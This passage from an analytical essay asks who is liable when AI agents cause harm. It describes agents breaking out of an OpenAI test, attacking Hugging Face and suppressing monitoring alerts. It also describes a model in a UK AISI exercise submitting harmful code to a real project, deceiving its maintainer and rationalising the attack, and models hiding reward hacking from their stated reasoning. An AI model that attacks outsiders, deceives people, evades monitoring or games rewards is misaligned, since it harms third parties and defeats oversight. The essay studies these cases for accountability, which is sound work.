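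The panel's warning was too general to help OpenAI much with this test. METR's figure is more useful, but cheating on a task is very different from attacking another company. The best evidence comes from inside OpenAI, because it involves the company's own agents and systems. Axios reports that OpenAI revealed in August that agents had spent weeks exploiting its testing systems before the attack. Whether this shows that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack depends on when its staff found out. If engineers knew in June, OpenAI had good reason to stop or redesign the test. If they only discovered it afterwards, OpenAI can say it didn't know, but it may still be at fault, since a company running such tests should watch for agents exploiting its systems.

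METR's investigation cannot settle that question. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and how the behaviour had developed. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and they say those agents made mistakes.

In September, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel says that the incident combined three conditions for losing control of AI that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Its "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping up with what agents can do. Its graver concern is that current training can lead agents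 to adopt goals of their own and knowingly violate safety instructions.

How foreseeable the breakout was depends on the explanation. Any competent security engineer can foresee what may happen if a company isolates hacking agents badly. It is harder to foresee which goals an agent will pick up in training, though the panel denies that this was a one-off. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accuse the panel of treating a company's misconduct as a technical mystery and neglecting ordinary corporate liability. That is a little unfair, given what the panel says about basic security, but they are right that OpenAI could be at fault for poor isolation whatever made the agents break out.

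An expert named Saxe told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, but admitted not knowing the details of OpenAI's setup. The known damage was modest. Xinhua reports that the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments badly and misled the public about safety. The suit also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigators, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

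According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If most of the 80 happened before July, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it could not have expected another. Incidents from August or later would show only that the problem continued.

The same caution applies to other evidence Bonta cites in the complaint. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later a research report found that more capable models are harder to supervise. These reports support an order to change OpenAI's practices now, but they don't show what OpenAI knew in July unless it had found the problems long before it reported them.

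OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company also said that since the incident it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions.

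The reply may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it does little to show that the harm was unforeseeable. If every major laboratory had noticed the problem by July, OpenAI could have foreseen it too. Common practice also doesn't settle what reasonable care requires. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs did not carry such radios, but the court thought that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

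California's case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares, rather than on ordinary negligence. The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on what the company said about safety and could succeed even if the attack was unforeseeable. Under AB 316, OpenAI probably cannot defend itself by arguing that the agents acted autonomously, but it can still dispute foreseeability.

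The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. But the state's demands that OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them are likely to matter more.

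### Harm that nobody ordered

It is unclear whether American law covers harm that an AI agent causes without anyone telling it to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, summarises a Bloomberg report in which legal experts doubt this. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended an attack on Hugging Face. The experts are also unsure whether the builder of a model or the business using it should be liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

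Weil's warning is most convincing for crimes that require intent. A civil negligence claim does not, so Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI failed to guard against a foreseeable kind of intrusion. The claim would still face obstacles because many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

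Two proposals in Congress would treat foreseeability differently. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to be liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Courts would still have to decide which dangers a developer could have foreseen, because those dangers determine which limits are reasonable. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. That would avoid most of the argument about what OpenAI knew, but it would treat careful developers the same as careless ones.

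A third proposal borrows from the law on animals. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) explains that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard would classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether an identifiable person or organisation can answer for them. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, and a system that prioritises emergency patients is like a pit bull, but both have owners who must pay for the harm they do. Open-source models that thousands of people copy and modify are like foxes, and dangerous agents that nobody controls are like wolves.

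The Hugging Face attack fits the pit bull scenario better than the wolf scenario, where Farrar places it, because the agents were running in a test that OpenAI had started, and everyone knew whom to ask about them. The comparison with dogs is also useful because the traditional common-law rule, which many American states have since replaced, did not require owners to know whom their dog would bite next. Owners were strictly liable for a bite if they knew the dog was dangerous, and an earlier bite was the usual proof.

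### Evidence that would settle foreseeability

For AI agents, the equivalent of an earlier bite is a dated record of incidents. A court would need to know when each of OpenAI's 80 or more incidents happened, who learned of it and when, and how closely it resembled the July test. A group of state attorneys general has told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Risk assessments that staff wrote before the test would be especially valuable, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

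The court would also need to know how many runs had gone without incident. Suppose one run in 10,000 leads an agent to attack an outside system. Someone who gives an agent one task could reasonably regard the risk of an attack as remote. A company that launches 20,000 runs should expect two attacks, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. The same rate can make harm foreseeable for a developer but not for an individual user.

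This calculation assumes that each agent acts independently, which was not true in July. METR looked at 533 agents that were already exchanging messages before the attack and found that over 90% of them quickly joined it. A developer that had tested its agents only one at a time could have measured a low rate and been badly wrong about a large group. Its estimate would be good evidence of foresight only if the tests had resembled the conditions in which the agents were used.

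Knowing why the agents behaved as they did would also help show whether OpenAI could have foreseen it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether such behaviour comes from specific training runs that reinforced it or emerges unexpectedly. If OpenAI rewarded agents for passing tests by any method, and they often passed by cheating, it had reason to expect more cheating. If the behaviour appeared suddenly in a new model, incidents involving older models would be weaker evidence that OpenAI should have expected it.

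A goal-setter that did not build its system depends on what the developer tells it. According to California's figures, a business that used one of OpenAI's agents could have learned of 27 incidents from public disclosures, while OpenAI knew of more than 80. The business may have been unable to foresee a harm that OpenAI could easily foresee. A business can reduce this disadvantage by asking for incident rates before it buys and running its own trial. For example, a lender could give an agent 1,000 old applications with known outcomes, including some from people who had taken parental leave, and count how many it refuses because of the leave. If the agent refused 30 for that reason, the lender could not later claim that another such refusal was unforeseeable.

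## Can explanation methods find the cause?

A party that could not foresee a harmful decision may still be able to find out afterwards what caused it. For a credit score, the usual tools are feature attribution, which divides the score among the facts about the applicant, and counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to those facts that would have reversed the decision. With a language model, investigators can also read the reasoning the model writes before it acts, or replay an event with some circumstances changed. Each method can find causes only among the things it varies. An investigator therefore has to vary the choices of the goal-setter and the means-setter to learn which of them caused a harm.

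### Dividing up the score

The best-known form of feature attribution uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out what a team earns together. The calculation starts with an average applicant and swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each step. A fact may move the score more or less depending on which facts came before it, so the method averages over every possible order. The contribution of fact *i*, out of *n* facts, is

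φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other facts, and |S| is the number of facts in S. The term v(S) is the expected score of someone who shares the real applicant's values for the facts in S and is otherwise average. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before *i*.

Suppose the 40 and the 2 in the vendor's formula are the averages among applicants. An average applicant then earns 40,000, has spent two months out of work, and scores 60. If we first change income to 42,000, the score rises to 61, and changing months out of work to 12 then lowers it to 46. In the other order, the score falls to 45 and then rises to 46. Either way, income contributes +1 and months out of work −15.

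The order never matters in a linear score like this one, and the formula shrinks to

φᵢ = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

That gives the same +1 and −15, which together account for the whole 14-point difference between this applicant and an average one.

### Searching for a change that reverses the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017. A program searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would produce a different decision. For the loan, either of two changes mentioned earlier would be enough. Nine months out of work instead of 12 would give a score of 50.5, and an income of 50,000 instead of 42,000 would give a score of exactly 50.

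Which change is smaller depends on how the program weighs months against income. If one month counts as much as 1,000 of income, a change of three months is smaller than a change of 8,000. But programmers often divide each change by the typical difference between applicants. If that difference is two months and 15,000 of income, the change in months becomes 1.5 and the change in income becomes 0.53, so the income change is smaller. The vendor would then tell the applicant to earn more, without mentioning the year of leave.

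### The choices that both methods hold fixed

Both methods change only the applicant's data. They hold fixed the vendor's choice to include months out of work and the lender's choice of cut-off. Without the vendor's term for months out of work, the applicant would have scored 61. (The earlier score of 64 comes from keeping the term but not counting parental leave.) With a cut-off of 45, the lender would have accepted the score of 46. Either change would have led to a loan, but a standard explanation would not reveal this.

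Nothing in Shapley's mathematics requires the "team" to consist of facts about the applicant. An investigator could apply it to the two companies' choices instead:

| | Cut-off of 45 | Cut-off of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the months term | 61, accepted | 61, accepted |
| With the months term | 46, accepted | 46, refused |

The refusal happens only when both choices are in place, so each accounts for half of it. But this split depends on which alternative cut-off is used for comparison. If that alternative were 47, the applicant would fail with the months term and pass without it under either cut-off, so the vendor's choice would account for the whole refusal. The calculation can't determine which other cut-off the lender might reasonably have used, so the investigator has to decide.

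### Disagreement between methods

A linear score leaves little to dispute once everyone agrees on the averages, but neural networks are harder to explain. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often met conflicting explanations. The paper also compares six attribution methods on four datasets. The methods often ranked different features as most important, and sometimes differed on whether a feature counted for or against the result.

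Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, traced some of the disagreement between explanation methods to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. They made the methods agree more by dividing the data into regions with weak interactions and explaining each region separately.

Explanation methods can mislead even when they agree. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that for moderately complex models, Shapley values and similar methods can be no better than random guessing at showing how a model would respond to a change. Suppose the vendor had taken a flat 15 points from anyone with more than six months out of work. The attribution, measured against the same average applicant, would still be −15, but cutting the gap to nine months would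 not raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and testing the model directly. For the loan, that means rerunning the applicant's file with a gap of nine months, then six, then none.

### Explainers with something to lose

The company that explains a refusal may also have to defend it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Bordt, Finck and colleagues, argues that such a company can choose among methods and settings until it finds an explanation that is hard to contest. Outsiders can't easily check that explanation without access to the model, and if they had full access, they could test the model without needing the explanation.

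The vendor could do this without lying. Suppose it compares the applicant with other people with long gaps in employment, who on average earn 48,000 and have spent 11 months out of work. Someone with those averages would score 50.5. Compared with this group, the applicant's income contributes 0.5 × (42 − 48) = −3 and months out of work contribute −1.5 × (12 − 11) = −1.5. The vendor would tell the applicant that income mattered twice as much as the gap. The arithmetic is as correct as it was for −15 and +1, but the penalty on leave has almost disappeared from the explanation.

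Cryptography can prevent some manipulation. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets a vendor prove that it calculated an explanation from its actual model by an agreed procedure, while keeping the model secret. This would stop the vendor from using one formula and explaining a different, harmless one. But someone other than the vendor would still have to choose the comparison group, or the vendor could prove that it had correctly calculated a misleading answer.

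### What a model's stated reasoning reveals

An agent built on a language model often writes out its reasoning, though it has no short formula to examine. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic tested how well such reasoning reveals what influenced an answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

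In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where a flaw let it earn rewards for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These models are old, and the hints were easy to use without thinking. When METR repeated the hint experiment later in 2025 with hints that took several steps to work out, the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a complicated plan than about a simple influence. An agent needs no calculation to mark an applicant down for a year of leave, so it could do that and write only about the applicant's debts.

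### Fine-tuning or instructions?

A developer shapes a model by training it, and a business that deploys it does so by giving it instructions. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of training and instructions on the reasons models give. They took rules of thumb about fairness and cheating from a dataset based partly on Reddit discussions. For each of three fairly small open models, they fine-tuned (further trained) one copy on the original rules and another on reversed rules that favoured self-interest, and left a third copy unchanged. They then gave each copy dilemmas about secrets and favouritism with no added instructions, with instructions to follow the norms, or with instructions to break them.

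Two of the researchers sorted a sample of the models' reasons without knowing which condition each came from. Without added instructions, self-interest was the main reason in 85% of the answers from the LLaMA copy trained on reversed rules. Instructions to break the norms produced the same percentage in the copy with no extra training. Instructions to follow the norms removed the self-interested reasons even from the copy trained on reversed rules.

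An investigator who reads a self-interested reason in a model's output can't tell from it whether the developer or the deployer put it there. Running the model again without the deployer's instructions would help. If the self-interested reasons disappear, the instructions made the difference. If they remain, the training was probably enough by itself, though the instructions might have been enough too, as when two loan officers refuse the same applicant and either refusal would have been sufficient.

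The 85% figures come from only 20 answers per condition, so the true rates could plausibly range from about 64% to 95%. The effect of the training also varied. Moral reasons still made up about 70% of the Qwen model's answers after the reversed training, and the Pixtral model's answers were often incoherent. The reversed training texts were more than twice as long as the originals and all came from one AI model, so some of the effect may be due to their style.

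Nguyen and colleagues want companies to record the reasons models give for their actions and treat them as testimony, even if those reasons do not reflect the process that produced the action. These records would help an auditor notice a change in a model's behaviour. The researchers' own results show why it would be a mistake to treat the testimony as proof of the cause.

### Finding the faulty agent in a team

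When several agents share a task, an investigator may not know whose reasoning to read. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected records of failed tasks from 127 teams of AI agents. People marked the decisive error in each record, meaning the earliest step that would have led to success if the agent had got it right. The researchers then asked language models to find the same errors. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent, but only 14.2% for finding the exact step.

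Researchers soon improved on this by making models reason about alternatives. West, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, had a model infer a hidden cause, propose the smallest correction, and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. On records from automatically designed teams, their method found the right step 47% of the time, compared with 17% for the standard method. On harder records from teams that people had designed, the figures were 29% and 12%. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) went further by replaying failed runs with corrected steps, then used the results to train a small model that outperformed much larger ones.

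Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer mistakes at this, but the list of possible causes would still be too short. Suppose one of the lender's agents summarises bank records, a second describes the year of leave as unemployment, and a third refuses the loan. A perfect method would identify the second agent, but it would not show whether the vendor had failed to teach the agents the difference between leave and unemployment, or whether the lender had told them to treat every employment gap alike.

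### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave agents a hacking exercise: retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Some of them took unauthorised action against real people and organisations instead. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and to deceive its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

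In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had both set the task and trained the models, but here UK AISI set the goal and Anthropic had built the means. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, states that the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

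UK AISI listed several ways it had contributed. It had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. It had not forbidden the agents to use the internet against outsiders or to deceive people, because that had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. Mistakes in some of the task instructions also led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. Those mistakes cannot fully explain the behaviour, since agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

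Anthropic at first stressed the conditions of the test. In its first public statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. At the end of August, it pointed out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the model had been "deliberately given internet access" and was running without its usual safeguards. On 23 October, both organisations published inquiries into the model's own part in the incident.

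### Replaying the attack with changed facts

Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the people it targeted as simulated characters in the exercise. If it did so only because it lacked the information to tell that they were real, AISI's setup would look like the main cause. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the harmful code and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on to continue. They replaced misleading words, such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

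The model then continued from the edited summary, with a simulator replacing the internet so that nobody could be harmed. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no added facts to all 16. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

After about four additions of information about the maintainer, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 additions, so missing information about the maintainer does not explain why it carried on.

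The replays began when the plan was already under way, so they do not show what Mythos 5 would have done if it had known the facts at the outset. This could matter because XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models attacked less often when they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped an attack once they had begun it. The target in each replay was also in fact simulated, and a model might have suspected this. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay results for this reason, but think such suspicion had little effect on their findings about Mythos 5.

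In a further experiment, the researchers kept all 16 additions and inserted a section that explicitly told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays, which they rightly find worrying, but the prohibition prevented most of the attacks that facts alone had not. AISI had given no such instruction in the original exercise. A general ban written in advance might work less well than a warning about the exact attack the model was about to carry out, but the result suggests that the lack of one made a difference.

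The model's explanations were poor evidence of what had influenced it. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that did not support its answer. In 90% of its responses, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 types of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task.

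Someone reading the models' reasoning would also have missed many warning signs. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues add that Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged a similar earlier incident, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

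### Swapping the model

Replacing Mythos 5 with other models comes closer to testing Anthropic's contribution. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clearly defined target, and counted how often each model attempted the last stage of an attack on an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
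| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Each figure is based on 200 to 500 runs. Every model did the same exercises, so differences this large must come mainly from the models. Not every model attacks when an evaluator sets a hard task and leaves internet access open. But some of the low figures may make the models look safer than they are. Opus 4.8 usually ran out of room for its long reasoning before the exercise ended, and practical obstacles stopped it and GPT-5.5 more often than concern about harm did.

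Anthropic's later models had a lower attack rate than Mythos 5, but this does not show that Anthropic found and fixed the fault. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they realised they were being tested. The possibility of a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and much more often in the newer models' reasoning. Better training and awareness of being tested could each explain the lower attack rate.

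### What remains open between AISI and Anthropic

The replays changed what the model knew and which model was running, but not how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5. A standard explanation of the loan likewise leaves the vendor's formula unchanged. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish a task, but they had no access to information about that training and call their evidence indirect. AISI's decisions also stayed largely fixed, because its researchers kept the filters off in every experiment.

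Closing the internet connection would have protected the maintainer, and no experiment is needed to show this. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) accepts that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. So AISI's open connection and Anthropic's model were both but-for causes of the attack, like the lender's cut-off and the vendor's penalty. The inquiries do not establish how much each contributed, or which of Anthropic's decisions produced the model's behaviour.

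A better experiment would vary both organisations' choices together, as Nguyen and colleagues varied training and instructions. AISI could run the original exercise with and without a ban on contacting outsiders, and with solvable and unsolvable tasks. Anthropic could train the model with and without the rewards that AISI suspects, and test each version in every variant of the exercise. If the ban stopped both versions from contacting outsiders, AISI's decision to leave it out would look more important. If only the version trained without those rewards left outsiders alone when there was no ban, that would point to Anthropic's training.

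Both organisations have an interest in the answer, which is the problem Bordt and colleagues identified. The organisations reduced this problem by sharing transcripts and findings, and AISI published results that reflect badly on its own test. But AISI used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that was among those tested, to run the simulations and classify the results. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. METR can use them to check whether the two organisations interpreted the model's behaviour correctly, but it would need Anthropic's training records to find out where that behaviour came from.

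## Does knowing the cause settle who is to blame?

If investigators had everything they lacked in the AISI case, including the training records, a replay for every decision and an explanation method that never erred, they could say exactly which choices led to the harm. For the refused loan, we already know that the vendor's penalty and the lender's cut-off were both but-for causes, but we still can't tell from this whether the vendor or the lender deserves blame. That also depends on what each knew, intended and owed the applicant, and what else it could have done.

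### Degrees of responsibility and blame

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, made part of this difference exact. They start with an election. If Mr B wins by six votes to five, any one of his voters could have changed the result. If he wins 11–0, no single voter could have, though it seems odd to say that nobody's vote caused the victory. They give each cause a degree of responsibility:

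degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this choice. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each of Mr B's voters scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch first, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. Anything that was not a cause scores 0.

In the loan case, changing either company's choice alone would have reversed the refusal, so k is 0 and the score is 1 for each choice. The Shapley calculation gave each choice half of the refusal because it divides a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern score each choice separately, so their scores need not add up to 1.

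Now suppose the lender also had a rule against anyone with a year's gap in employment, and its software checked the gap and the score at the same moment. The vendor's penalty and the gap rule would each have been enough to reject the application. One would have to be removed before the other made the difference, so k is 1 and each gets a responsibility score of 1/2. The vendor's responsibility score has halved even though the applicant is no better off, because it measures how critical a choice was rather than how bad it was.

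The number also describes the responsibility of a choice, not of a company. If an investigator treated the lender's gap rule and cut-off as one decision, the lender could have prevented the refusal on its own, while the vendor could not. Even so, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports evidence that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

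To bring in knowledge, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame. They list the situations that a party thought possible before it acted, work out its degree of responsibility in each, and take the average, weighted by how likely the party thought each situation was:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) × degree of responsibility in s

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows who has the live bullets. The man who has them has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. But all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, if each thought he had a one-in-ten chance of firing the fatal shot. Even if a ballistics expert later identified with certainty which rifle caused the death, all ten men would still have done the same thing with the same knowledge.

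In the loan example, suppose that when the vendor sold its formula, it thought there was a 0.2 probability that the lender would use a cut-off of 50 and a 0.8 probability that it would use 45. With the lower cut-off, the penalty would not have caused this applicant's refusal, so the vendor's degree of blame is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. If the lender, when it chose 50, thought there was a 0.1 probability that the formula contained such a heavy penalty for time out of work, its degree of blame is 0.1.

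Those figures use what the companies actually believed, but blame can also be calculated from what they should have believed. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. Given what the doctor believed, the degree of blame for the patient's death is 0. A lawyer might argue that the side effect was well documented, so the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. Given what the doctor would have believed after doing so, the degree of blame is high.

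The vendor could likewise have asked its customers about their cut-offs, and the lender could have asked what counted as time out of work. If the answers would have raised both probabilities to 0.9, the results are:

| | Degree of responsibility | Blame, on what it believed | Blame, on what it should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Lender | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The lender's blame rises ninefold between the last two columns, although the formula, the cut-off and the refusal are the same in both. To choose between the columns, a court has to decide how much a lender must find out before it judges people by somebody else's score. That depends on the lender's duties, which a causal trace cannot establish.

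An explanation produced after the refusal does not change any figure in the table either. Once the lender reads that the gap lowered the applicant's score by 15 points, it knows for certain that its cut-off made the difference, but it did not know this when it chose the cut-off. Chockler and Halpern note that the calculation can also use a person's beliefs after the event, and that the doctor's figure would probably rise once the patient had died. They add that different legal theories have treated all three sets of beliefs as relevant. The later beliefs are a poor guide to blame, though, because nobody can act on knowledge they do not yet have.

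### What the numbers leave out

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of both definitions. They write that President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that to judge whether he acted wrongly, we would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have followed.

The same is true of the vendor. If its application form could have asked about parental leave in one extra question, it had little excuse for treating leave as unemployment. If no lender had that information and dropping the months would have let in many more borrowers who default, it at least had a reason. Its degree of blame is 0.2 in both cases, and would still be 0.2 if a manager had kept the penalty because they wanted fewer parents among the borrowers, though most people would think that much worse than an oversight.

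The degree of blame also leaves out duty. The applicant's 12 months of leave was a but-for cause of the refusal, so its degree of responsibility is 1. Suppose the applicant had read that lenders dislike gaps in employment and, before taking the leave, put the chance of a later refusal at 0.6. The applicant's degree of blame would then be 0.6, three times the vendor's and six times the lender's. That is absurd as a moral judgement, because the applicant had no duty to avoid taking leave, while the two companies had a duty to treat applicants fairly. Anyone using these numbers to assign blame must first decide whose conduct fell short of a standard.

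The vendor's degree of blame also depends on how we describe the harm. Suppose the vendor sold the formula to 20 lenders and thought each had an independent 0.2 chance of using a cut-off of 50. The chance that at least one would use it is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If people with a year of leave apply to all 20 lenders, the vendor's degree of blame is 0.2 for this applicant's refusal but about 0.99 for the refusal of at least one such applicant. As with foreseeability in negligence, describing the harm by its kind lets us blame a party that could not have predicted the particular case.

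Identifying a cause can involve judging what is normal. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that takes normality and typicality into account, because both are known to affect what people call a cause. If every other lender used a cut-off of 45, people might name this lender's 50 as the cause of the refusal. If every other lender used 50 and no other vendor penalised leave, they might name the penalty, even though the formula and the applicant's score would be the same.

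### Explanations that misdirect blame

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations may also misdirect blame. It starts from Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to respond to the reasons they acted on. If software attaches reasons to its decisions, people may see it as acting on reasons and blame it instead of the company that built it.

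Evidence supports several steps in this argument. Lima and colleagues cite a study in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, and others in which people relied too heavily on a system's recommendations, partly because they trusted its explanations too much. Psychologists have also found that people blame an agent more when they think it acted intentionally or could have prevented the harm. But Lima and colleagues only infer the decisive step, that adding an explanation leads people to blame the machine more. They did not compare people's reactions to the same harmful decision with and without an explanation.

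Lima and colleagues make a similar argument about the people whom decisions affect. Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactual explanations partly because they help people contest a decision or get a better result next time. Lima and colleagues reply that the control these explanations seem to offer is often an illusion. A person who learns that a bank refused a loan for lack of collateral may have no way of getting any. If others still believe that the explanation gave the person control, they may hold that person responsible for the next refusal.

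Lima and colleagues support their claim about a false sense of understanding with research in which people misused AI explanations even when they had a background in AI. They offer less support for the claim that observers then blame the victim, though it is plausible in the loan case. An applicant who learned that nine months out of work would have been enough, and later took another year of leave, would know that a refusal was likely. Chockler and Halpern's formula would then give the applicant a higher degree of blame, which is one more reason not to use it without asking who had a duty to whom.

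A company could exploit both effects by drawing attention away from its own choices and towards the machine's reasoning or the applicant's options. Lima and colleagues therefore prefer models simple enough to understand from the start. If a company must add explanations afterwards, they want it to avoid presenting the system as an agent and to test how recipients understand the explanations. They do not conclude that designers are always solely to blame.

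### Mock jurors and the machine's share

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to the blame people put on a machine once they learn that it cannot bear any. The experiment asked 199 people in the United States, recruited through an online research platform, to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked book manuscript and the deletion of a business's data.

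The participants first learned simple versions of the legal tests for carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system. Next, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In a final round, they learned some legal rules about compensation and saw a calculator that turned their percentages into dollars.

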